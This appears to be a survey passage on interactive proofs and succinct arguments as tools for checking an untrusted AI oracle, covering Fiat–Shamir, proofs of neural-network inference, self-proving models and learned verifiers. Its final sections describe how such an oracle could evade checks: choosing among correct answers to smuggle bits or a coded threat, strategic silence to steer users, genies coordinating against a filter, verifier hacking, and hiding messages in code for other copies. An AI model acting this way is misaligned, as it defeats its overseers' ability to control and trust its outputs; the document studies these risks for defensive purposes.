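The scrambling program takes many steps but has to store only the latest number. For computations like this, Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum (2016), in *Constant-Round Interactive Proofs for Delegating Computation*, gave a protocol in which the verifier's time depends on the computation's memory and not its depth. It handles polynomial-time computations that use at most *n*^σ bits of memory, for some small constant σ. The verifier's time is close to *n* plus *n*^δ times a polynomial in the memory, for any chosen constant δ above 0. A smaller δ requires more rounds, but the number of rounds does not grow with the input length.

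The prover sends snapshots of the computer's memory taken at regular intervals. With 999 snapshots, a claim about a billion steps becomes 1,000 claims that one snapshot leads to the next in a million steps. Checking all of them takes as long as running the program, and checking a few at random would probably miss a single false one. Reingold and colleagues therefore developed a way to check many claims together with much less work than checking each one separately.

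Chen and colleagues found a simpler way to do this, in which one false claim causes errors in many places. Each claim has a row in a table that lists the true snapshots between the start and end of that claim's stretch of the program. The starting snapshot determines the true row even if the claim is false. The prover sends short checksums of the table, designed so that any two different tables that match them differ in many rows. So at most one table close to the true one can match the checksums.

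If some table matches the checksums and differs from the true table in only a few rows, the prover has in effect committed to it. When one of the original claims is false, this table must contain a false step, so running the protocol on its shorter steps produces a test that the table almost certainly fails. If no such table exists, the true table would need changes in many rows just to match the checksums. In both cases, the true table is many rows away from any table that matches the checksums and passes the test. The verifier can then use a further protocol to narrow the problem down to a small random sample of rows, and repeat the procedure on those.

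Researchers have since extended this approach to longer computations with any polynomial amount of memory. *Efficiently Batching Unambiguous Interactive Proofs* (Berger, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reached running times of *n* to an exponent proportional to √(log *n* / log log *n*), the first improvement in nearly ten years. In June 2026 Chen and colleagues increased the exponent to a multiple of log *n*. For a computation of *T* steps, their verifier runs in time polynomial in the memory and in 2^√(log *T*). If *T* is 2^100, 2^√(log *T*) is 2^10, or 1,024. The honest prover still needs time polynomial in *T*, so this would help only with computations that someone has the computing power to run.

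Goldreich shows that doubly efficient proofs with statistical soundness and an almost linear-time verifier exist only for problems that can be solved in almost linear memory. Each conversation between such a verifier and the prover is short enough to fit in that much memory, so a machine can solve the problem alone by going through every possible conversation. The proof that one prover cannot go beyond PSPACE uses the same method.

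### Succinct arguments

Kilian's 1992 protocol avoids this limit by giving up statistical soundness, and can confirm the result of any polynomial-time computation, whatever its depth or memory. The prover writes out a probabilistically checkable proof, in which checks at a few random points would expose a false claim, but keeps the proof on its own computer. A cryptographic hash function prevents the prover from changing the proof later.

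A hash function turns a string of any length into a short one, typically 256 bits. The prover divides the proof into blocks, hashes each block, then hashes the results in pairs until a single hash is left, called the root. With four blocks *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, the root is

*h*(*h*(*h*(*a*), *h*(*b*)), *h*(*h*(*c*), *h*(*d*))).

The prover sends the root before the verifier chooses which blocks to read. If the verifier requests *c*, the prover sends *c* along with *h*(*d*) and *h*(*h*(*a*), *h*(*b*)). The verifier hashes *c*, combines the hash with the other two values and checks that the result is the root. Once it has all the blocks it requested, it runs the usual test on them.

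For a proof with 2^40 blocks, about a trillion, each opening contains 40 hashes of 32 bytes, or 1,280 bytes in total. If the test reads 60 bits, each in its own block, the verifier receives about 77 kilobytes. To open the same position in two different ways, the prover would need a collision, meaning two different strings with the same hash. Finding one by trial in a good 256-bit hash function takes about 2^128 attempts, or about ten trillion years at a billion billion attempts a second.

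Collisions must exist, because there are far more strings than hashes. So convincing proofs of false claims also exist, and the user relies on nobody being able to find them. This property is called computational soundness, and no one has proved that any hash function provides it. Goldreich explains that proving it would be hard because the existence of a protocol with only computational soundness would imply that PSPACE contains problems that no randomised polynomial-time algorithm can solve. Most theorists believe this, but nobody has proved it.

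The assumption is weakest when the oracle may be better at mathematics than any human researcher. Cryptographers trust a hash function because skilled people have tried and failed to break it, but researchers eventually broke some widely used ones. They published collisions for MD5 in 2004 and for SHA-1 in 2017, in both cases using a flaw that made the search much shorter than trial and error. The oracle might find such a flaw and not disclose it. The user would then accept its false proofs, because they would pass every check.

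Users can choose longer hashes, which protect against a faster search but not necessarily against a new mathematical idea. If the computation has a shallow circuit or needs little memory, they can avoid the problem by using a protocol with statistical soundness. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives protocols with either statistical or computational soundness for some computations that consult human judgment, and the computationally sound ones have more efficient checks.

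### Removing the conversation

Kilian's protocol is interactive, so it convinces only the verifier that chose the random numbers. Micali removed the interaction in the 1990s with a method that Fiat and Shamir had introduced in 1986 for digital signatures. The prover hashes its own messages and uses the result in place of the verifier's random numbers. It can then publish the proof as a single file, and anyone can check it by recomputing the hashes and running the verifier's tests. Many blockchains rely on proofs of this kind.

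The Fiat–Shamir transformation lets a cheating prover retry in private. In a conversation, the verifier catches a prover that gets questions it can't answer. When the questions come from a hash, the prover can change a detail of its proof, look at the new questions and repeat this until it gets ones it can answer. An error of one in a million is then far too high, because a computer can make a million attempts in seconds. Designers typically aim for an error of about 2^−128. If each check catches a false proof half the time, that takes 128 checks. With three openings per check, the file grows to about half a megabyte.

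Security proofs for this method usually treat the hash function as perfectly random, but a real hash function is a short program anyone can run. Researchers had long known of specially designed protocols that are secure with a random function and insecure with every real one. In 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov showed that a standard protocol has the same weakness. This protocol combines a commitment with the layer-by-layer protocol of Goldwasser and colleagues, and companies were already using versions of it.

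For any choice of hash function, an attacker could construct a computation and get the verifier to accept a proof that it produced an output it never produces. The computation includes the hash function, so it can calculate in advance the questions that are supposed to be unpredictable. The attacker could also rewrite any program so that it still gives the same output on every input, but the verifier accepts a proof of a false output. Testing the program's outputs would not reveal the change.

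The main form of the attack requires the cheater to choose the program, so a user who writes the program is much safer than one who accepts the oracle's version. Cryptographers responded with ways to keep the computation from predicting the questions. One is to use a hash function that is too complex for the circuit to evaluate. Another, which Gal Arnon and Eylon Yogev proposed in 2025, adds a small computational puzzle to the transformation. These changes block the known attacks, but that does not prove the method is secure with a real hash function. A user who can talk to the oracle directly can avoid the problem by tossing coins to choose the questions, as in Kilian's original protocol.

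### Proving what a neural network computed

Succinct arguments can also prove that a particular neural network produced a particular output. The network's owner publishes a commitment to its weights, the numbers learned in training. For each answer, the owner then proves that these weights produce that output from the given input. The proof can keep the weights secret. Neural networks suit these methods because most of their computation is matrix multiplication arranged in layers.

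Proving a large model's computation is still slow. In 2025 Wenjie Qu and colleagues reported that their system, zkGPT, could prove a computation by GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, in under 25 seconds. Another system reported that year, zkPyTorch, took about 150 seconds per token (a word or part of a word) for the version of Llama 3 with eight billion parameters. At that rate, proving an answer of 500 tokens would take about 21 hours, while a graphics processor can generate the answer in well under a minute. A user who has the weights and suitable hardware would do better to run the model again. The proof is useful mainly when the owner keeps the weights secret or the user has only a weak computer.

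Such a proof shows that the model with the committed weights gave this answer to this question. The user can therefore catch a company that charges for a large model but secretly runs a smaller one, or someone who alters the answer in transit. To know that the weights belong to the advertised model, the user also needs someone trustworthy to have tested the committed model. Most of these systems also do the network's arithmetic in rounded whole numbers, so the proof may be about a slightly different model from the one people normally use.

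The proof shows that the model produced the answer, not that the answer is true. If someone asks a model whether a bridge design is safe and it wrongly answers "yes", the model's owner can still give a valid proof that the model produced that answer. The proof is also valid if the model has learned to deceive, because running its weights does produce the false answer. To check the answer itself, the user needs a program that defines what a correct answer is, such as a calculation of the loads on the bridge, and a proof that this program accepts the design.

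## Whether an oracle that knows the answer can prove it

An honest oracle can correctly report that a formula is unsatisfiable and still be unable to prove it. A proof requires messages that convince the verifier, and these can be much harder to compute than the answer. Merlin has unlimited computing power, so he can always compute them. A real system might be excellent at answering one kind of question but unable to do the calculations that a proof requires.

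In *The Complexity of Decision versus Search*, Bellare and Goldwasser (1992) asked when being able to decide a problem is enough to prove the answers. They call a proof system *competitive* if the honest prover needs only polynomial time and correct yes-or-no answers to instances of the same problem, though cheating provers may have unlimited computing power.

### Proving with yes-or-no answers

An oracle that can tell whether any formula is satisfiable can prove a "yes" even if it replies only "yes" or "no". The user asks whether the formula can be true when *x*₁ is true. If the oracle answers "yes", the user keeps that value, and otherwise makes *x*₁ false. The user then does the same for each remaining variable in turn, with the earlier values fixed. For a formula with 100 variables, 100 questions give the user a value for every variable, and the user can check that these values satisfy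 the formula. False answers may cause this final check to fail, but they can't make an unsatisfiable formula pass. A similar method works for every NP-complete problem.

Proving that a formula is unsatisfiable is harder than proving that it is satisfiable. The sum-check protocol can do it, but the prover has to evaluate polynomials at numbers that don't stand for true or false. For example, "*x* and not *x*" becomes *X*(1 − *X*), which is 0 when *X* is 0 or 1 but −90 when *X* is 10. With 100 variables, the prover has to add up an enormous number of such values exactly, and nobody knows how to do this using only answers about satisfiability.

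In the best known protocol for proving unsatisfiability, the prover must be able to count satisfying assignments, which is probably much harder than telling whether one exists. Toda proved around 1990 that a counting oracle is enough to solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, so if a satisfiability oracle were enough for exact counting, the hierarchy would collapse. Some other protocol might let a weaker prover show that a formula is unsatisfiable, but nobody has found one.

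An oracle that can decide whether quantified formulas are true can also prove its answers. An algorithm with polynomial memory can compute every message of the honest prover in Shamir's protocol, so a question such as "Is the 17th bit of this coefficient a 1?" is in PSPACE and translates into a question about whether another quantified formula is true. An oracle that answers only such questions can therefore supply the whole proof, one bit at a time. An oracle for the permanent can prove its answers in much the same way, because the prover's polynomials can be computed from the permanents of other matrices.

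For squares in modular arithmetic, the "yes" answers are the difficult ones to prove. Modulo 77, 23 is a square because 10² = 100, which leaves remainder 23, while 6 is not a square. To test the claim about 6, the verifier picks a random *r* that shares no factor with 77 and uses a secret coin toss to choose whether to send *r*² or 6*r*², reduced modulo 77. The oracle must say which was sent. If it can recognise squares, it always answers correctly. If 6 were a square, both numbers would be random squares, and the oracle could only guess.

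To prove that 23 is a square modulo 77, the oracle could send its square root, 10. But for a large modulus, finding square roots is as hard as factoring the modulus, and nobody knows how to factor using only the ability to recognise squares. Bellare and Goldwasser point out that every known way to prove a "yes" answer, interactive or not, requires the prover to be able to factor, except for some special moduli, such as products of a fixed number of primes.

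They also showed that some problems in NP have no competitive interactive proof, under an assumption about doubly exponential-time algorithms. Their argument uses a problem with very few instances. If a prover can reach only about log *n* instances in polynomial time, the oracle's answers to all of them come to about log *n* bits. A user could try every combination of those bits in polynomial time and would not need the oracle. A competitive proof would therefore make the problem easy, which the assumption rules out. Such problems are artificial, and nobody has proved the same for a natural one.

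If the user accepts computational soundness, an oracle that reaches its answer by running a known program can instead give a succinct argument that the program, run on this formula, outputs "unsatisfiable". Micali (2000), in *Computationally Sound Proofs*, presented such proofs as an effective way to confirm the hardest claims in coNP. The oracle needs only somewhat more time than the program took, but the user has to know that the program is correct. Such an argument doesn't help with a neural network that recognises unsatisfiable formulas without following any method that people have proved correct.

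### Checking a program with its own answers

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan introduced program checkers in 1989 for a user who has a program and doesn't know whether it works. The checker is a fast randomised algorithm that takes an input *x*, runs the program on *x* and then on other inputs of its choice. It must meet two conditions:

- If the program is correct on every input, the checker accepts its answer on *x* with high probability.
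- If the program's answer on *x* is wrong, the checker reports a fault with high probability.

If the program's answer on input *x* is right but the program is wrong on other inputs, the checker may either accept the answer or report the program as faulty. The checker never needs a second, trusted program for the same problem.

Blum and Kannan's checker for graph isomorphism tests a "yes" answer by using the program to find the renaming that turns one graph into the other. Suppose the program answers that the paths 1–2–3–4 and *b*–*d*–*a*–*c* are isomorphic. The checker marks point 1 by attaching a cluster of extra points, all joined to each other, that is too large to occur in the original graph. It then attaches the same cluster to each point of the second graph in turn and asks the program whether the marked graphs are isomorphic. The answer is "no" for *a*, which is in the middle of its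 path, and "yes" for *b*, which is at an end.

The checker keeps both marks and repeats the search for point 2 with a cluster of a different size. It ends with the renaming 1→*b*, 2→*d*, 3→*a*, 4→*c* and confirms that this renaming turns one graph's lines into the other's. For two graphs with 150 points, it asks at most 11,325 questions. If the graphs are not isomorphic, no renaming can pass this check, so the checker always catches a false "yes".

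Now suppose the program answers that a hexagon and a pair of triangles are not isomorphic. The checker uses the shuffling test for non-isomorphic graphs, with the program as the prover. The checker secretly picks one of the two graphs at random, shuffles it, and asks whether the result is isomorphic to the hexagon. A correct program answers "yes" exactly when the checker picked the hexagon. If a program wrongly claimed that two isomorphic graphs were not isomorphic, it would have to guess which one the checker had picked, and it would pass 20 questions with probability about one in a million.

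This checker also works on an oracle that chooses false answers based on earlier questions, because neither half assumes that the answers are fixed in advance. The checker that Babai and colleagues found for EXP-complete problems does need fixed answers. The table shows what is known about oracles that can only decide a problem.

| Problem | Can the oracle prove "yes"? | Can it prove "no"? | Is there a program checker? |
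|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability (NP-complete) | Yes | Not known | Not known |
| Graph isomorphism | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Value of a permanent (complete for counting) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Quantified formulas (PSPACE-complete) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chess on an *n* × *n* board (EXP-complete) | If its answers are fixed | If its answers are fixed | Yes |

Whether NP-complete problems have checkers is an open question. For satisfiability, the verifier can check a "yes" by asking the 100 questions about variables, so a "no" is again the difficult answer to check. Bellare and Goldwasser showed that, under the same assumption about doubly exponential time, some problems in NP have no checker. In practice, programs that solve satisfiability problems often write out a proof when the answer is "no", as with the 200-terabyte proof about Pythagorean triples.

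### Correcting rare errors

A checker can detect a fault but can't supply the right answer. For some problems, though, a user can recover the right answer from a program that is wrong on a small share of inputs, even without knowing which ones. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld developed this method, called self-correction, around 1990.

Suppose a program is meant to multiply its input by 37 modulo 101, but is wrong on about 5 per cent of inputs. One of these is 10, where it outputs 12 instead of 67. To find the correct value for 10, the user draws a random number, say 25, and runs the program on 25 and 35 instead of 10. The program returns 16 and 83, and the difference is 67. This works because the function is linear, so *f*(*x* + *r*) − *f*(*r*) = *f*(*x*).

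Each question on its own is a completely random number, so it has a 5 per cent chance of getting a wrong answer, whatever *x* is. Both answers are therefore right at least 90 per cent of the time. If the user repeats this 25 times and takes the most common result, the chance of error is below one in five million.

Richard Lipton showed at about the same time that the permanent has a similar property. For example, the matrix *A* with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) has permanent 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10. The user draws a random matrix *R*, say with rows (1, 0) and (2, 1), and asks for the permanents of *A* + *R*, *A* + 2*R* and *A* + 3*R*. These are 20, 32 and 46. The permanent of *A* + *tR* is a polynomial in *t* of degree at most 2, so the three answers determine its value at *t* = 0, the permanent of *A*, as 3 × 20 − 3 × 32 + 46 = 10.

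In general, the user works modulo a prime larger than *n* + 1 and asks the program for the permanents of *n* + 1 matrices, each random on its own. For *n* = 20, if the program is wrong on at most 1 in 63 matrices, all 21 answers are right at least two thirds of the time. So a program that computes the permanent of nearly every matrix can be used to compute it for every matrix.

Testing a random sample of an oracle's answers may miss a rare lie about the question that matters most. Self-correction helps when that question is about a permanent, because the user can replace it with random questions, and a sample can fairly estimate how often the oracle lies about those. The user still needs some way to check the sample, such as an interactive proof for each answer in it. Each question is random on its own, but together they can reveal the original question. An oracle that sees both 25 and 35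 can subtract them, work out that the user wants to know about 10, and lie. The user therefore has to keep the oracle from connecting the questions, for example by restoring it to the same saved state before each one.

Satisfiability probably has no self-correction of this kind. Feigenbaum and Fortnow proved in the early 1990s that the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its third level if an NP-complete problem could be reduced to random instances of itself with all the questions chosen in advance.

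### Training a model to prove its answers

A neural network trained to give accurate answers does not automatically learn to prove them, so it can be right nearly all the time and still be unable to provide a proof. Gozon and Tian (2026) explain in *Self-Proving LLMs*, lecture notes from an MIT course, that completeness guarantees that an honest prover exists but does not provide a way to compute it.

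*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes training a model both to answer correctly and to prove its answers to a verifier. The verifier is an ordinary program that people write by hand and prove sound, meaning that on every input, and against every prover, it accepts a wrong answer with probability at most *s*. The model receives an input, gives an answer and then replies to the verifier's questions about it. The model is β-self-proving if the verifier accepts with probability at least β on inputs drawn from a chosen distribution.

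β is an average over inputs, whereas soundness holds for every input. An average guarantee is the most one can ask of a learned prover, which will sometimes fail. A β-self-proving model also answers correctly with probability at least β − *s*, because the probability that it gives a wrong answer and the verifier accepts it is at most *s*.

Amit and colleagues describe two ways to train such a model. In transcript learning, an honest prover holds many conversations with the verifier, and the model learns to predict the prover's side of them. This requires a supply of successful proofs. When finding a proof is hard, one can sometimes start from the proof and build the question around it. For example, Pratt's certificate that *p* is prime requires the factors of *p* − 1, which are hard to find when *p* is large. One can instead choose the factors first, multiply them, add 1 and test whether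 the result is prime, as with 2 × 41 + 1 = 83. A model trained on such examples may learn the habits of whoever constructed them and do worse on other inputs.

The second method, reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, needs no examples. The model holds its own conversations with the verifier, and training makes the accepted ones more likely. A model that never convinces the verifier has no accepted conversations to learn from, so one can use transcript learning first.

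Amit and colleagues proved that transcript learning can succeed with a number of examples proportional to the square of the proof's length, so a proof twice as long needs up to four times as many examples. The theorem relies on simplifying assumptions that neural networks don't generally meet.

They tested both methods on the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000, where a proof consists of two whole numbers. In an example from the lecture slides *Self-Proving Models* (Paradise, 2026), the model answers that the greatest common divisor of 92 and 78 is 2, and gives −11 and 13 as proof. The verifier checks that 2 divides both 92 and 78, and that −11 × 92 + 13 × 78 = 2. Any number that divides both 92 and 78 must also divide this sum, so no common divisor can be larger than 2. A false answer can never pass, so *s* is 0.

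The model was a small transformer with 6.3 million parameters, and the test used 1,000 pairs of numbers that were not in the training data.

| Training | Correct answers | Answers proved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript learning, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcript learning with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

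Every proved answer is correct. After plain transcript learning, the model gave a correct answer without a valid proof 38.5 per cent of the time, and about 97 per cent of the answers the verifier rejected were correct. A user can therefore rely on an accepted answer but learns almost nothing from a rejection, even if the oracle never withholds a proof on purpose.

Verifier feedback helped, but it took four million training steps, compared with 100,000 for transcript learning. The best results came from showing the model some intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm, the standard way to calculate the two numbers in the proof. The model did more than copy these steps, since it also proved answers for pairs that need more steps than any training example had shown.

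Greatest common divisors are easy to compute, so nobody needs an untrusted model for them. Each new kind of question also requires a new verifier and a newly trained model. Harder problems can need proofs that are less like ordinary text. Gozon and Tian note that the proof in the protocol for PSPACE consists of polynomial coefficients, which a model trained on ordinary language can't be expected to produce. Such a protocol may also not tolerate small mistakes. In the sum-check protocol, a single wrong coefficient usually makes the verifier reject a true claim.

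Training against an automatic check has become common for large language models. Lambert and colleagues used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards for the Tülu 3 models in November 2024, and Amit and colleagues regard this technique as a version of their second method. But Paradise notes that the verifiers in this work have rarely been provably sound. A typical example is a set of tests for a computer program. A faulty program can pass all of them, and a model rewarded for passing may learn to write such programs. Paradise lists "verifier hacking" among the possible results of training against a verifier that is sound only on average.

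### When the verifier is also trained

For many tasks, nobody can write a sound verifier. Someone who asks for a program in plain English may have no formal description of what it should do, and without one the program can't be proved correct. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) studied how a weaker network could learn to be the verifier from examples with known answers. It built on the prover–verifier games that Anil and colleagues introduced in 2021, in which the prover sends a single message.

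Hammond and Adam-Day added one protocol in which the verifier can question a single prover over several rounds, and another in which it questions two provers that can't communicate. With ideal players, these can confirm the claims in PSPACE and NEXP respectively, as in the classical theory. They proved that a strategy for the verifier and prover is a valid proof system exactly when it is approximately an equilibrium of a certain game. In this game, the verifier first commits to a strategy, aiming to minimise its error on the worst possible input, and the prover then responds as well as it can. Such an equilibrium is difficult to find. Ordinary training minimises the average error on the training examples, which can leave some inputs where the verifier is almost always wrong.

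Hammond and Adam-Day's first experiment used graph isomorphism, with 10,000 random graphs of about ten vertices. They limited the verifier's network so that it could not solve the problem alone. After training in a protocol with one prover and several rounds of messages, the verifier was almost always right. It did not improve in the protocols with one message or two provers. They attribute this difference to the task, which the verifier can solve by picking a vertex in one graph and asking the prover for the matching vertex in the other.

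In the second experiment, GPT-4o tried to convince the weaker GPT-4o-mini about short Python programs. Half of the programs had a subtle bug, which typically changed only seven characters. Verifiers that could question one or two provers were about 11 per cent more accurate than a verifier trained alone. The two-prover version also had the fewest programs that the verifier got wrong in all ten attempts.

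Some of this gain may come from a weak baseline. The training used only conversations in which the verifier had reached the right verdict, which made the solo verifier reject far too many programs. When Hammond and Adam-Day replaced some of the verifier's verdicts with the correct ones during training, the solo verifier became much more accurate, while the average accuracy of the other protocols changed little. In every protocol, though, the change reduced the number of programs on which the verifier was always wrong.

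A fixed, sound verifier protects the user on every accepted answer, even when the model has been trained to fool it. With a learned verifier, the user knows only how well it did against the provers in the test. If it wrongly accepted 1 per cent of faulty programs in the test, a new prover could still learn to write programs like those and get nearly all of them accepted. Hammond and Adam-Day warn that their methods should not be taken as a guarantee of safety. They add that the training teaches a powerful model to mislead a weaker one, a skill it might also use on people.

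Later work has tried to separate the quality of a proof from the quality of the answer. Kirchner and colleagues trained models in 2024 to write solutions that a smaller model could check. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) objects that their definition of a checkable model also requires its answers to be correct, even though a model can be wrong on some problems and still give sound, checkable proofs on others. The paper proposes leaving the solver unchanged and training a second model to rewrite its solutions so that they are easier to check but keep the same answers. If the original answer is wrong, the rewritten solution should fail the check.

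A sound protocol protects the user only if the verifier carries it out correctly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the classical theory models the verifier as an algorithm that performs every check exactly. Earlier work by Zhang and Sedoc on people questioning a language model also idealised the verifier and assumed that the rounds were independent. A person who overlooks an error in one round may well overlook the same kind of error in the next, so asking 20 questions does not necessarily reduce the error as it does in the taste test.

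## An oracle that chooses among correct answers or stays silent

A sound protocol stops an oracle from proving false claims, but many questions have more than one correct answer, and the oracle can pick whichever suits it. *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* gives two examples. A valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis could also contain a coded threat, and a program that correctly predicts the motion of galaxies could also be a destructive AI.

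Suppose a user has weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4 kilograms and needs 5 or 6 kilograms of ballast. The oracle answers with four bits, one per weight, where 1 means that the weight is used. Four answers pass the check: 0101 (2 + 4), 0110 (2 + 3), 1001 (1 + 4) and 1110 (1 + 2 + 3). By choosing among them, the oracle can send two bits of information that the user didn't ask for. If a trillion designs for a machine pass a check, the oracle can send about 40 bits this way, and it can search the designs for one with a weakness that the check doesn't cover.

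The oracle can also stay silent, and the user can't tell whether it was unable or unwilling to answer. For a problem in PSPACE, a capable oracle could have proved either a "yes" or a "no", so its silence isn't evidence for either answer.

### Asking for the first answer in the alphabet

The user can remove the oracle's choice by asking for the shortest certificate and, if several are equally short, the alphabetically first of them. All four ballast strings have the same length, so the only acceptable answer is the alphabetically first, 0101. The user can find it one bit at a time with yes-or-no questions. For each "yes", the oracle has to give the checking program a complete string that passes, and the program then discards the string.

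| Does any passing string... | Answer | Bits found so far |
|---|---|---|
| exist at all? | Yes | none |
| begin with 0? | Yes | 0 |
| begin with 00? | No | 01 |
| begin with 010? | Yes | 010 |
| begin with 0100? | No | 0101 |

This takes five questions, or *n* + 1 for a string of *n* bits. If the user knows only that the shortest certificate is at most 1,000 bits long, they can find its length with about ten more questions by repeatedly halving the range. In Christiano's version, the user asks up to two questions per bit, because after a "no" for 00 they also ask about 01.

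The method fails if the oracle can say "no" without proof. Suppose the oracle is steering the user toward 1110. It falsely answers "no" for strings beginning with 0 and for strings beginning with 10. It then truthfully answers "no" for 110 and "yes" for 1110. The user gets a string that passes the check and has no sign that the oracle skipped three others that also pass.

Each "no" is a claim in coNP, because it means that no string with a given beginning passes. For the beginning 00, the user can try all four strings and find totals of 0, 4, 3 and 7 kilograms. With 100-bit strings, there would be 2^98 to try, and no short certificate is known for such claims in general. The oracle can still prove them with the sum-check protocol. It can then skip the separate questions, send 0101 directly and prove the single claim that no earlier string passes.

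Goldwasser, Grossman and Holden (2017), in *Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs*, studied protocols in which the verifier ends up with one particular solution or with nothing, whatever the prover does, except with a small probability of error. The sum-check protocol achieves this for every problem in NP, but the number of rounds grows with the length of the question. Earlier work by Hemaspaandra and colleagues implies that certificates alone are probably not enough. If every satisfiable formula had a single chosen solution that a verifier could recognise in polynomial time, under any rule for choosing it, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse. Goldwasser and colleagues extended this result to conversations, showing that a protocol that handled every satisfiable formula in a constant number of rounds would collapse the hierarchy to its third level.

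Graph isomorphism is an exception. The paths 1–2–3–4 and *b*–*d*–*a*–*c* match in two ways, and the alphabetically first match sends 1 to *b*. To prove that 1 can't go to *a*, the oracle uses the shuffling test on the two graphs, with 1 marked in the first and *a* in the second. It proves the rest of the match in the same way. All these tests can run at once, so the number of rounds stays constant.

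*Doubly-Efficient Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs* (2019) applies the idea to problems that already have polynomial-time algorithms. Its doubly efficient protocols let the verifier confirm that it has the one chosen solution.

An intelligent oracle might be able to find an answer but not prove that it comes first. A reader of Christiano's post suggested asking for a proof and evidence that it was the shortest. Christiano replied that a hundred clever people might prove the Riemann hypothesis in a hundred years but would probably never show that their proof was the shortest. He therefore asked only for the first proof the genie could find, which is harder to define and cannot be checked in the same way.

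### Adding constraints until one answer is left

Random constraints can leave a single answer without anyone identifying the first one. Valiant and Vazirani introduced this method in 1986, in *NP is as easy as detecting unique solutions*, to show that satisfiability stays hard even for formulas with at most one solution. For each constraint, the user tosses a coin for every bit of the answer to decide whether to include it, then tosses once more to decide whether the number of 1s among the included bits must be even or odd. Any given string satisfies such a constraint with probability 1/2.

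Suppose the first constraint on the ballast strings requires an even number of 1s among the first and third bits. This leaves 0101 and 1110. If the next constraint requires the last bit to be 0, only 1110 is left. The oracle can send that string or nothing, and the user's coin tosses determined which string it was.

Trevisan (2010), in *Computational Complexity Handout 7*, shows that if there are at least 2^*k* solutions but fewer than 2^(*k*+1), then *k* + 2 constraints leave exactly one with probability at least 1/8. Any particular solution survives with probability 1/2^(*k*+2). If it does, each of the others still has the same chance of surviving, and there are fewer than 2^(*k*+1) of them, so the probability that any of them survives is at most 1/2. A particular solution is therefore the only survivor with probability at least 1/2^(*k*+3), and summing over at least 2^*k* solutions gives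 at least 1/8. For the four ballast strings, the same argument with four constraints gives a probability of at least 4 × 1/16 × 13/16, or about 20 per cent.

The user usually doesn't know how many solutions there are, so in *Proof of Valiant-Vazirani, Counting*, Bun (2023) picks the number of constraints at random. This leaves exactly one solution with probability at least 1/(8*n*), or 1 in 800 for a formula with 100 variables. Trevisan instead tries every possible number, and after six rounds of this there is more than a one-half chance that at least one try has left exactly one solution.

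These guarantees are enough for Valiant and Vazirani's theorem, but an untrusted oracle can exploit the failed tries. If two solutions survive, the oracle can choose between them. If the user draws new constraints whenever the oracle is silent, the oracle can stay silent until a draw leaves the solution it prefers. Fifty draws with one survivor each would let it choose from up to fifty solutions. The user could make the oracle prove after each draw whether zero, one or more solutions survive, since the sum-check protocol can prove exact counts, but this would require the long conversation again.

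Extracting a trillion-bit proof one bit at a time could take two trillion questions. Christiano used random constraints to reduce that number. For a proof of up to a trillion bits, finding the length takes about 40 yes-or-no questions, and finding the right number of constraints takes about 40 more. One genie then sends the whole proof that survives the constraints. Both methods need honest "no" answers, but Christiano had no proofs for those.

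### Why rewards did not make the genie honest

Christiano's 2010 scheme used rewards instead. The owner summons a new genie for each question, and the genie has ten minutes to give the filter a proof with the required properties. After exactly ten minutes, the filter reports whether it received one, so the genie can't send a message through its timing. The owner then releases a successful genie into another world, where it can do no harm, and destroys an unsuccessful one. The genie can't fake a "yes", and because Christiano assumes it wants release more than anything else, it has no reason to accept a "no" if it can find a proof.

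Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in the comments on *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* that the genies could coordinate without contact, because each could predict what the others would do in the same situation. Another commenter suggested that they might all aim for the alphabetically first proof that contains a harmful message, and withhold any proof that would lead the owner to a different one. In the ballast example, the genies asked about 0 and 10 would sacrifice themselves so that the owner ended up with 1110.

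Christiano and another defender of the scheme replied that no genie would make this sacrifice, because it cares most about its own release and the other genies can't repay it once it is gone. This is correct if each genie chooses the better outcome for itself when it is questioned. But Wei Dai later asked whether the genies might commit to cooperating before they knew which of them would gain or lose from it. A genie that expected to gain on average could then keep its commitment even if it turned out to lose.

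Christiano came to agree that the scheme was unproven, and added to the post, "This scheme doesn't work at all." In his example of how the incentives could fail, an AI that only wants its reward button pressed might still not press it, because it suspects that it is in a simulation and that the real button will be pressed only if the simulated AI refrains. Nobody knew how to prove that a rational agent would never reason like this.

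### Steering the user by staying silent

In 2022, *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* proposed interactive proofs for the same purpose. The oracle must prove each "no", so false "no" answers fail regardless of its motives or how well its copies coordinate. If the question has only one acceptable answer, the user gets that answer or nothing.

The essay calls strategic silence a "potentially fatal obstacle" to this approach. Suppose the user asks for ten machines in turn and builds the first one for which the oracle provides a design. The oracle can get the seventh machine built by refusing to answer the first six questions and answering the next. Every answer it gives is the only correct one, but it has still chosen the machine. Over 20 questions, there are about a million possible patterns of answers and silences.

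One partial remedy is to modify or stop using a system that seems to be withholding answers. The user can compare several systems on questions of different difficulty and be suspicious if one solves hard questions but fails on easy ones. This works only if the user can predict how difficult a question is for an AI, which may be impossible for problems that no person can solve.

The user can also decide in advance which question will follow each possible reply or silence. The oracle could then steer the user only along paths the user had already examined. The essay points out that this might severely limit what the user can achieve, because they would have to work out the whole strategy without knowing the oracle's answers. The oracle's reply time is easier to deal with, because the user can set a deadline, treat a late answer as a refusal and release nothing before the deadline.

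### Exploitable search

Both remedies for the oracle's choice require a formal description of what counts as correct. Someone who asks an AI system for research advice or a large program usually has no such description. The AI can then choose among high-scoring answers to pursue another aim over many questions. Pfau and Irving (2025), in *Unexploitable search*, call this the exploitable search problem. For example, the AI might write working code that makes a later attack easier, or hide messages in the code for other copies of itself.

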